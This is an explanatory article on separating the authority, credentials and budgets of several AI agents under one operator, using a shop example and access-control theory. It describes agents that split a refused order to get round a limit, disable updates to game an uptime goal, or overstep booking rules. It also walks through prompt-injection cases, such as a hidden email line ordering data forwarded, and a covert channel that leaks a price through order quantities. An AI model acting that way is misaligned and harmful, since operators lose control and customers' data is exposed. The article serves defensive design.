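# Isolating the authority, budgets and credentials of several AI agents under one operator

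## What an operator separates when it runs several agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. The tools might send email, query a database, run code or pay an invoice. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agents and is responsible for what they do. An operator with more than one agent must decide what each may do, what each may spend and which passwords and keys each holds. Operators set separate limits in the hope that when one agent fails, the effects stay within that agent's limits.

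How an agent works determines where an operator can place limits on it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and describes the loop. A program called the runtime combines the agent's instructions, stored memory, tool descriptions and the latest message into one text and passes it to the model. The model replies with text. If the reply contains a tool call, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the task ends. The model can therefore only request an action such as a payment, which other software carries out. That software can enforce a limit whatever the model writes, whereas a limit in the instructions works only if the model follows them.

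Some agents also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of their task. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes systems that contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. A careful design lets the parent agent pass on narrower permissions than it holds but never wider ones, a rule called attenuation.

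### A shop with three agents

Suppose an online shop for kitchen goods runs three agents. A mailbox agent reads and answers customers' email. A purchasing agent buys stock. A bookkeeping agent reads customer and bank records and keeps the accounts. The owner can give each agent its own identity, permissions, budget, sandbox and memory, or let the agents share them.

An identity comes with credentials, which are secrets or tokens that prove to a service who is calling, such as passwords, API keys or access tokens. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, use the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants access, and they call it the "unit of accountability". When several agents share a credential, it is harder to account for each agent's actions, because the supplier's website has no way to identify which one placed an order. The owner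 might also let all three agents log in as herself. Mogull (2026), in *Islands of Agents*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, observes that desktop agents generally work this way and can do nearly everything their users can.

A permission is an action on a resource that a service will carry out for a given identity, such as reading a particular mailbox or creating an order with a particular supplier. Two agents can have separate identities but identical permissions. The owner can then see in the log which agent did what and can shut off one agent at a time, but each agent can still cause as much loss as if they shared an identity.

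A budget limits what an agent may use, in money, model tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), computing time or number of calls. A hard cap blocks further spending, whereas an alert only reports it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, includes a scenario in which a small flaw makes agents keep replanning and handing off the same vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. If the shop's agents share one token budget, a loop in the mailbox agent can leave the purchasing agent unable to order anything.

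A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent's code runs, separated from the host machine and from other agents. It limits which files the code can access and which network addresses it can reach. According to Pirch and colleagues, the protection is complete only if every relevant effect passes through the sandbox, so even one helper tool running outside it leaves the protection incomplete.

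Memory is what an agent keeps from one task to the next. It is shared memory when more than one agent can read it and at least one can write to it.

The owner of the shop, being careful, might settle on this:

| | Mailbox agent | Purchasing agent | Bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | own key to the mail server | own accounts with suppliers and the payment provider | own keys to the customer database and the bank |
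| Permissions | read mail, send replies | create orders up to €1,000 each | read records, write to the ledger |
| Budget | model tokens | model tokens; hard cap of €3,000 a week on payments | model tokens |
| Network access from the sandbox | mail server | six suppliers, payment provider | database, bank |
| Memory | own notes; writes to the stock list | own notes; reads the stock list, writes to the order file | own notes; reads the order file |

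The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They would object to the plan whatever its limits, because handling payments and bank records is both risky and sensitive.

### One purchase, check by check

Eleven customers write in one week to ask when the blue kettle will be back in stock. The mailbox agent answers them and adds a line to the stock list. The purchasing agent reads the line, compares suppliers and requests 40 kettles at €18 each, for a total of €720.

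The request has to leave the sandbox, so a network filter compares the supplier's address with the list of six and lets it through. If the shop uses a credential broker, a service that holds the password and adds it to approved requests, the broker adds it now, so the agent never sees the password and cannot leak it. The supplier's service verifies the credential, finds the identity behind it and looks up that identity's permission. The permission covers orders up to €1,000, so the €720 order passes. The payment provider compares the sum with what remains of the week's €3,000. Later the bookkeeping agent matches the invoice to a line in the bank statement and writes to the ledger. It can read the bank account but cannot move money out of it.

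These checks have to happen on every request. Saltzer and Schroeder call this requirement complete mediation in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their paper, and they distrust systems that save time by remembering an earlier answer. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a support agent keeps relying on stored approvals after an attacker has taken over one of its components, and the attacker moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

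None of the layers checks whether the shop needs forty kettles. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes the same gap with human staff, where technical measures may stop people from doing what they have no authority to do but cannot stop them from doing what their job entitles them to do. A foolish €720 order passes the same checks as a sensible one. The layers do limit the owner's loss, in this case to €3,000 a week at six known suppliers.

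The mailbox agent has no permission to pay for anything, but its line in the stock list led to a payment. The list is a channel, which is any route, intended or not, by which one agent can affect what another reads or does. The table of permissions does not show an agent's effective authority, which is everything it can bring about, including what it can get other agents to do.

### Least privilege

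The shop's table follows the half-century-old principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs that could be responsible when a privilege is misused. If a supplier receives a fraudulent order, the owner has one agent to examine first.

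The principle assumes that somebody knows what the job requires. This is harder to know for agents than it was for payroll programs, because an agent chooses its steps while it runs. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill, a written description of how to do a task, can lead to different tool calls depending on the context and the model. The owner therefore grants the purchasing agent whatever it might need in any week, which is more than it needs for any one order, and an agent that fails can use the extra access. Credentials that expire when a job ends, which the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, reduce this extra access but do not eliminate it.

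Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to minimise what users share, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. The extreme case is complete isolation, where neither information nor control can flow between compartments. A shop with completely isolated agents could never turn customers' questions into an order. The time-sharing computers of the 1970s posed the same problem. A completely isolated user might as well have had a private machine, but controlled sharing, though a simple idea, proved "surprisingly intricate" to build.

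### Three ways for an agent to fail

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a customer's email might end with a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the last fifty order confirmations to another address. The model receives this line and the owner's instructions as one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, so the problem may never be completely fixed. He recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do, and repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule,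 an agent that reads customers' email would have no payment tools. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the agent from reading other customers' mail, because the sender isn't allowed to read it. An agent that answers a whole mailbox needs that access, so it will always be able to reach data worth stealing.

An agent can also make a mistake without being deceived. The purchasing agent overlooks that the supplier sells kettles in cases of twelve and orders 40 cases instead of 40 kettles. The €1,000 limit blocks the order, which comes to €8,640. The same mistake on an order for four kettles would cost €864 and go through.

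An agent may also knowingly exceed its task. "Knowingly" here means that the agent's instructions included a limit, or a service had just refused its request, and the agent took another route to the same end. The word does not imply that the agent has an inner life. For example, if an order for €1,800 is refused, the purchasing agent might place two for €900. A related problem is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that must maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

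Some cases fit more than one category. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The agency treats the case as specification gaming, but it is unclear from the notice whether anyone had told the assistant about the booking rules, so the case might equally count as a mistake. NIST instead distinguishes attacks through data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still do harm.

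The three failures test a limit in different ways. An attacker who controls the input will look for the worst action the limits allow, so the owner should count everything the mailbox agent can reach as exposed. Even a leaky limit will often stop an agent that makes a mistake, because the agent isn't looking for gaps. An agent that works around refusals is looking for them, and there may be no hostile text for a filter to catch. Limits outside the model work without anyone having to identify which failure is occurring. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as wholly untrusted, much as an operating system has to stay secure whatever its users do.

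For large orders, the owner might also require her own approval. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege. When different parties hold the two keys, no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough. A second agent may not give the same protection, because two agents that run on the same model and read the same stock list may approve the same bad order for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share the thing that failed.

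### Why operators share all the same

Agents that share accounts and sandboxes are easier to set up. Three agents with nothing in common need three sets of accounts, three sandboxes and somebody to maintain them, while a single shared login can be used immediately. In the procurement scenario of the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives its agent broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. Pirch and colleagues credit convenience and easy set-up for the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and had more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by May 2026. The star count is weak evidence about motives, because it measures interest rather than use and doesn't show why anybody chose the software. Pirch and colleagues also expect finer permissions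 to lead to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests tend to grant too much.

A second advantage of a common memory store is continuity between tasks. An agent without memory treats every customer as new, and a common store lets the owner explain her returns policy once instead of three times. But the store keeps errors as well as facts. Pirch and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses its history to save space, a tool's error or a sentence planted by an attacker may pass into long-term memory and influence later tasks. With a common store, those tasks may belong to another agent.

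Agents also have to coordinate. The stock list exists because purchasing depends on what customers want, and the bookkeeper has to see an order to reconcile an invoice with it. Mogull describes chains in which a desktop agent calls an agent inside a software service, which triggers another in the company's own systems, each relying on trust extended by the previous one. Some safeguards also require contact between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on each handoff, but it also recommends redundant agents that check one another's output, which requires them to read it.

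### What each kind of evidence can show

For a fixed set of rules, an operator can use theory to determine whether any sequence of steps would give the mailbox agent the bank records. Reading the access list is not enough, because a user may be able to change it. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user can open a file, whether he can change who may open it, and whether he can change who may change that. The answer covers only the routes that the theory includes, and a forgotten stock list is not one of them. Published designs show that a mechanism is possible and what it would check, but not whether operators will switch it on correctly. In their study of four agents, Pirch and colleagues found that secure operation required detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

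Experiments measure rates, such as how often an injected email succeeds with and without a given control, but those rates apply only to the models and attacks tested. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that the results of current evaluations can change with small changes in wording, that evaluations capture real deployments only in part, and that models may behave differently when evaluated. One escape proves that a sandbox has a flaw, but a hundred failed attempts do little to show that it is secure. Saltzer and Schroeder call security a negative requirement because demonstrating it would mean showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat.

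Incident reports show whole chains of failure in working systems, including steps that no experimenter thought to test. They cannot show how often failures happen, because nobody counts the deployments in which nothing went wrong, and some failures stay hidden. For example, an attacker who acts through a trusted agent's identity leaves logs that look legitimate. Surveys cover many organisations but record only what people report about themselves. Mogull cites one in which 18% of organisations were highly confident that their identity systems could handle autonomous agents. An operator can have that confidence without knowing that its agents share a credential.

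## What access-control theory says about separate accounts

Separate accounts stop one agent from using another agent's credential directly, but it may still be able to get the other agent to use that credential on its behalf. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy named this problem after a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records.

### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy tells a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In about 1977, Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare let it write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The user had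 no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it and the billing records were lost.

The obvious repairs don't work. If the compiler refused file names in other directories, users could no longer send output to some places for good reasons. The compiler could not check for the name SYSX, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to that directory. A check for the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the code was correct at first and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version he recorded contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

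He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Security researchers call this ambient authority. A program uses it just by making a request, and the system allows the request if any of the program's permissions covers it. The shop's purchasing agent has ambient authority if it stays logged in to a supplier's website, because any order it submits goes through under that login, whether the order was prompted by the owner, the stock list or an advertisement on the supplier's page.

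*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. For example, an employee who may not open the HR database asks an agent to show all salaries, and the agent can open the database because of its administrative work. This definition assumes a logged-in user, but a stranger who emails the shop is not a user of its systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to cover the stranger by treating prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent uses the authority of the person who set the task to follow an instruction it found in an email or a web page.

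### Capabilities against access lists

An access list belongs to an object and lists the identities that may use it. A program requests the object by name, and the system looks for the program's identity on the list. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Under Hardy's remedy, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand over a capability for the output file instead of a file name. If the user may not write to the billing file, neither the user nor the compiler would have a capability for it, so the attack would fail without a specific check for it.

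Tymshare first tried a smaller change, a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two, and other kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

Access lists and capabilities can record the same permissions. In a table with identities as rows and objects as columns, an access list is a column and a set of capabilities is a row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) nevertheless rejects the claim that the two systems are equivalent. The table shows who may do what at one moment, but not how a program selects the permission for a particular request, which is the step the compiler got wrong. The paper also rejects the beliefs that capabilities cannot confine a program and that they cannot be revoked.

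In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a capability system for agents that delegate work. Each capability specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many further levels of delegation it allows. Delegation follows the rule of attenuation. Revoking a capability also revokes every capability derived from it, so a sub-agent that starts after the owner has cancelled the job can no longer act. In the shop, the owner could replace the purchasing agent's standing login with a token for one order of up to 40 kettles from one named supplier, valid until Friday. If an email steered the agent towards another supplier, the token would not authorise the order.

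### When the deputy is a language model

Capabilities would have protected the compiler because its code fixed which capability served which purpose, so no user input could make the statistics routine write elsewhere. A language model that holds two capabilities chooses between them by reading text, and some of that text may come from an attacker. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted data into the same context. An attacker can therefore still confuse the model about which capability to use, even though capabilities remove this confusion from the operating system.

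A false entry in the stock list could still lead the purchasing agent to order 40 unwanted kettles, because its token permits that order.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general result about leaks for any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, data label, operation, destination and chain of delegation, but ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends. If the monitor permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also permit a secret sent in its place when everything else is the same, because the facts it checks are the same. Outsiders can then read the secret.

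Their tests found leaks where the proof predicts them. Of 26 attacks they constructed, 18 leaked a secret without a monitor and three leaked one with the capability monitor. All three involved a code-review agent whose legitimate job was to post comments in public. A list of permitted destinations let the same three through. The capability monitor also blocked ten other cases that the list allowed, in which an agent acted after its task had ended or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. Because the researchers designed the attacks to probe the monitor's limits, these counts are not estimates of how often real attacks would succeed.

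The remedy also needs narrow tokens. In another test, the monitor stopped all 45 attacks under a minimal grant. When the researchers added one external destination to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded.

Popular agent software often lacks even this much. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent sees. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", but it differs from Hardy's capabilities because access to a payment tool does not specify whom the agent may pay. By default, none of the three checks the values in each call against a policy that blocks whatever it does not allow, though developers can add this check. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain's standard code carried out a call that changed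 a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly tells company security teams that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

Models do attempt such calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a comparison of 27 models in which injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in about 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in about 19%, with wide variation in both groups.

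### The effective authority of the shop's agents

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes two simple ways to set the authority of each agent in a chain. Letting each agent inherit everything the human may do violates least privilege, but agents that work only under their own service identities may be unable to finish the job. The paper adds that no widely deployed system fully solves this problem for agents that delegate to one another.

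Even perfect delegation covers only permissions that agents hand over on purpose. Surapani and colleagues therefore draw both a delegation graph, which shows who gave authority to whom, and an information graph, which shows where text came from and where it can go. The mailbox agent's line in the stock list, which led to a payment, appears only in the information graph.

Effective authority combines the permissions with the flow of information. Let P(i) be the set of permissions that agent i holds. Draw an arrow from i to j if i can write to a channel that j reads and acts on. Let R(i) contain i and every agent that can be reached from i by following arrows. The effective authority of i is then

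E(i) = the union of P(j) over all j in R(i).

Not counting access to the shared files, the mailbox agent has two permissions (read mail, send replies), the purchasing agent has two (place orders, make payments), and the bookkeeping agent has three (read customer records, read bank records, write to the ledger). With no channels, R(i) contains only i, so each agent's effective authority equals its own permissions. The stock list adds an arrow from mailbox to purchasing, and the order file adds one from purchasing to bookkeeping. The mailbox agent now reaches both of the others, so its effective authority grows from two permissions to all seven.

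If the owner then lets the mailbox agent read the ledger, so that it can tell customers whether their refunds have gone out, the new arrow completes the circle.

| Number of permissions in E(i) | No channels | Stock list and order file | Mailbox agent also reads the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox agent | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Purchasing agent | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Bookkeeping agent | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The mailbox agent's number is the same in the last two columns, but letting it read the ledger creates a way for bank data to leak. Before, a hostile email could at worst cause the bookkeeping agent to read bank records and write nonsense, because no channel carried the records back to anyone who could send them out. Now the bookkeeping agent could copy a bank balance into a ledger note, and the mailbox agent could email it to a customer. To protect secrets, the owner has to check whether data can get back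 to an agent that can send it out, as well as whether a hostile message can reach an agent that can read the data.

The union also ignores amounts, which the order limit and the weekly cap still restrict.

E(i) can be too large, because it assumes that the receiving agent will do anything a message suggests. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes topological bounds on authority from behavioural ones. Roughly, a topological bound depends only on which programs are connected, while a behavioural bound also uses knowledge of what the programs do. Someone who has read an ordinary program's code can often rule out most of what the connections would allow. A language model has no such code, so the owner must largely rely on the topological bound.

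E(i) can also be too small if the owner has forgotten a channel. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures the authority of agent systems by finding the smallest groups of participants that can together bring about an outcome. Its measure of what a whole system can do is a lower bound because an undiscovered route can only add more such groups.

### Confinement and covert channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is about overlooked channels through which a program can leak data. In the paper's scenario, a customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it doesn't pass the data to anyone else. Lampson points out that a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a malfunction, which produces incorrect results.

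He sorts the possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Even a file lock works, because one program can open a file or leave it closed, and another can learn one bit by trying to open it. Legitimate channels are meant to carry some information to the outsider but can carry more, such as a bill whose amount encodes part of the data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the slowdown.

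The purchasing agent's orders are a legitimate channel of this kind. Suppose a supplier wants to know what a competitor charges, and the purchasing agent has been deceived into revealing the price. At €18 per kettle, the €1,000 limit allows orders of 1 to 55 kettles, so the quantity in each order can encode one of 55 values. Three orders can encode 55 × 55 × 55 = 166,375 combinations. A price under €100, in whole cents, has only 10,000 possible values, so three orders are enough to reveal it. They cost at most €2,970, which is within the weekly cap, so they look like ordinary orders to anyone checking the limits.

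A shared token budget could serve as a covert channel. The bookkeeping agent could vary its token use from minute to minute, and the mailbox agent could read the pattern from the remaining balance. This works only if the mailbox agent knows the code. An agent that makes a mistake will not send such signals, and a changing balance cannot persuade an unsuspecting agent to do anything. Covert channels are a minor concern for an owner whose agents already exchange free text. They become important when she has closed the easier routes and still has something that an attacker would work hard to steal.

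Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program, and he considers it impractical. His alternative allows calls but requires that any untrusted program a confined program calls also be confined. If the shop owner wants to confine the mailbox agent, she must therefore also confine the purchasing agent that reads its notes, but the purchasing agent has to contact suppliers to do its job.

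A confined program must also keep no memory between calls. An agent that keeps notes breaks this requirement even when it has its own account and sandbox. Separate accounts for the three agents do not keep customers' data apart, so the mailbox agent may note one customer's address on Monday and reveal it to another customer on Tuesday.

Lampson proposes masking legitimate and covert channels, which means that the customer, not the program, determines what goes into them. The owner could mask the orders by having an ordinary program calculate quantities from past sales, leaving the agent to choose only when to order. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones slows it down unreasonably. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option,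 which is to limit how much a covert channel can carry and accept the remaining leak.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to content an attacker may control, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. A single tool can provide all three. Willison describes GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public issues that anyone can write, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

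Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Property [C] is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions, such as payments, that send no data to the attacker.

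The shop's mailbox agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' email, has access to the whole mailbox and sends replies. Meta uses an email assistant with the same problem as its example and offers three remedies. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which a shop cannot do. It could work without private data, but then it could not answer questions about orders. Or it could send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Limiting the agent to replying to the sender would not help, because the attacker would be the sender.

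If the owner splits the agent in two, each new agent can satisfy the rule by having only two of the properties, but the pair can still be attacked. Suppose a reader agent opens the mail and searches the mailbox, which gives it [A] and [B], and a reply agent looks up orders and sends mail, which gives it [B] and [C]. The reader passes a summary of each email to the reply agent. An attacker can write an email that makes the reader add a request for the last fifty order confirmations to its summary. The reply agent then finds the confirmations and sends them. The attack follows the path from [A] to [B] to [C] that Meta says its rule should interrupt, but the path now runs through two agents.

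The split does not satisfy the rule once the owner considers where the summary came from. Text that an agent writes after reading untrustworthy input is itself untrustworthy, so the reply agent also has property [A]. Meta allows an agent to start a new session with an empty context, but the same problem arises there if a summary is carried over from the old session, because it can contain the attacker's instruction.

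Dividing the properties can work if the message between the agents has no room for an instruction. The reading agent could be allowed to send only an order number and its choice from twelve reply templates. An ordinary program would check that the order belongs to the sender, fill in the template and send it. The owner would answer any email that fits no template. A successful injection could then do little more than select the wrong template, but the shop would give up the agents' fluent answers to unusual questions.

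An agent with only two of the properties can also be dangerous. Willison, writing as simonw in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of [A] and [C] as safe, although an agent that reads untrustworthy text and can change things may do harm without private data. An agent that cancels orders on request would be an example. Meta states that the rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

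### Separation of duties

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that commercial systems mainly need to prevent fraud and error, whereas military systems mainly protect secrets. One of the two mechanisms they described was separation of duties, which businesses had used since long before they had computers. In their example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise payment. Someone who could do all four could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived, but dividing the steps among four people means that the fraud requires a conspiracy.

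The shop's purchasing agent both orders and pays. The owner could move payment to the bookkeeping agent and have it pay only when the order, a delivery record and the invoice agree. This helps only if the delivery record comes from a source other than the purchasing agent. If the bookkeeping agent learns about deliveries from the order file, the purchasing agent can still trigger payment for undelivered goods by writing a false line in that file. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) models this situation with a payment executed by an agent that can't observe the true state of affairs and has only a claim, which may be wrong or out of date. The model keeps separate graphs for who can send messages, who can authorise and who can execute, and a right to send messages carries no right to authorise. It also counts independent credential holders rather than agents, since several agents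 may depend on one credential.

The software has to require every approval. *SARC* (2026) distinguishes actions that need the authority of all relevant parties from those that need the authority of any one, and warns against systems that default to the second rule without anyone having decided on it. If any one approval is enough, adding a reviewer gives an attacker another agent to deceive. *AuthorityLens* offers a way to check whether the reviewer's approval is required. If the purchasing agent can complete an order by any route without the reviewer, the reviewer is not a control on that order.

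Separation of duties relies on the difficulty of conspiracy, since a dishonest employee has to find a willing partner and risks being reported. Two agents with a common-cause failure can defeat this control without any agreement between them.

### When two safeguards fail together

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose two safeguards each fail to stop a bad order with probability p, and a share b of each safeguard's failures has a common cause that defeats both. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model. The common cause occurs with probability bp. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons with probability (1−b)p, and both do so at once with probability ((1−b)p)². The total is

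P(both fail) = ((1−b)p)² + bp.

Willison mentions that vendors of prompt-injection filters often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which would correspond to p = 0.05, the value used here.

| Share of common failures, b | Probability that both fail | Bad orders that pass, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0070 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.0256 | 26 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 50 |

An owner who assumes independence expects 2.5 bad orders in a thousand to pass. If half of the failures are common to both safeguards (b = 0.5), about 26 pass, roughly ten times as many. Even at b ≈ 0.046, common failures account for half of all double failures. A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because at b = 0.5 the probability that all three fail is 0.025³ + 0.025, which is still about 0.025.

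The model assumes that both safeguards have the same p, that a common cause always defeats both, and that the remaining failures are independent. It also assumes that common and separate failures never coincide, which makes little difference at these values. The most doubtful assumption for agents is that p is fixed, because an attacker can choose the cases that are hardest for the safeguards and try again after each failed attempt. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in fifty would be about 12% for b = 0 and 73% for b = 0.5.

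The value of b for agents is not known. Experiments on how often different models make the same errors are relevant, but they do not give b for a particular pair of safeguards in a particular shop. The owner can still judge what two safeguards share. The €1,000 limit does not depend on a model or on email, so a message that deceives the purchasing agent has no effect on it. A second agent that uses the same model and reads the same stock list shares almost everything with the first. If the owner approves orders after reading only that list, her check still depends on the same list.

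## How published designs assign identities, credentials and permissions

A limit on one agent works only if the service that enforces it can distinguish that agent from the others. Published designs therefore give each agent its own identity and manage its access from registration to removal. Most reuse standards written for ordinary software. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) do this in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's standards. They treat an agent like any other workload, meaning a running program that needs an identifier and credentials.

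### From registration to removal

The shop owner first registers the purchasing agent. In guidance published in July 2026, Microsoft recommends recording the name of the person responsible for the agent, what the agent may do, and why. That person approves changes to the agent's permissions and responds when something goes wrong. In a large company the record can go out of date, and Mogull points out that whoever configured an agent may no longer work there.

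The agent then needs an identifier. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one per agent, and it must stay the same for the life of that identity because permissions and log entries refer to it. Any program could claim the identifier, so their design uses a credential to link it to a cryptographic key that the agent controls. They call fixed API keys an antipattern. A fixed key works for anyone who copies it, does not identify the caller, usually stays valid for a long time and is hard to replace.

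The identity system can check what software an agent runs, and where, before issuing a credential. The shop's system might issue the purchasing agent's credential only to the approved program in the purchasing sandbox. The system renews the credential automatically before it expires and can repeat the check each time. An agent that has just read a malicious web page would probably still pass, because its software and location have not changed.

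An agent's credential proves who it is. To get access for a particular job, the agent requests a token from an authorization server, usually through the OAuth 2.0 protocol. The token can list the services that should accept it, the operations it covers and when it expires. Microsoft advises operators to keep the agent's identity stable and make its extra permissions temporary. A purchasing agent, for example, could normally have permission only to ask for prices, and receive permission to order when a job requires it. Microsoft warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice if nothing makes it expire.

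When the order arrives, the supplier's service checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether it covers orders with this supplier. Microsoft recommends that every service repeat these checks on each call, even when the software that coordinates the agents has already checked the request. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent also proves with each request that it holds a private key, so a thief who finds a token in a log file cannot use it without the key.

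Both the supplier and the shop should then log the order. Microsoft's list of fields includes the agent's identity, its role, the resource, the action, the time and any user the agent acted for. Each entry should also include an ID that every system logs for the same job, so that an investigator can trace the kettle order from the agent to the supplier. A log of only the model's replies is not enough for this, because it does not show which tool calls ran or what the services allowed.

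If the owner suspects the agent, she can tell the authorization server to stop issuing it tokens, and its access ends when its current token expires. Kasselman and colleagues present short token lifetimes as an alternative to revoking each credential. Short lifetimes help less against an agent that is already misbehaving, because the purchasing agent could spend its whole weekly €3,000 in a few seconds. A token that works for a single order would limit the loss to €1,000. Microsoft also advises operators to practise disabling an agent's identity, replacing its credentials and undoing its actions.

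When the shop retires the agent, the owner should delete its identity as well as its credentials. If she leaves the identity and its permissions in place, anyone who can issue a new credential for it can restore the old access. Deleting identities by hand is unreliable because an agent may have accounts with many services. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST, discusses possible tools, including SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across several systems.

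### Acting for itself or for a user

When the purchasing agent restocks overnight from the stock list with nobody present, it acts under its own identity, so its token identifies only the agent, and the supplier applies the agent's permissions. When it carries out an instruction the owner has just typed, it acts on behalf of a user, and the supplier may also need to know who that user is.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another. The agent's software sends the authorization server a subject token for the owner and an actor token for the agent. The server checks both and decides whether the agent may act for the owner. An optional field in the owner's token, `may_act`, can help it decide by identifying who may act for her. The server then issues a new token with the owner in the subject field, `sub`,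 and the agent in the actor field, `act`, an arrangement the standard calls delegation.

If the software sends only the owner's token, the result can only be impersonation. The new token identifies only the owner, so the supplier cannot tell the agent's orders from hers. Giving an impersonation token a narrow scope and a short lifetime can still limit the damage.

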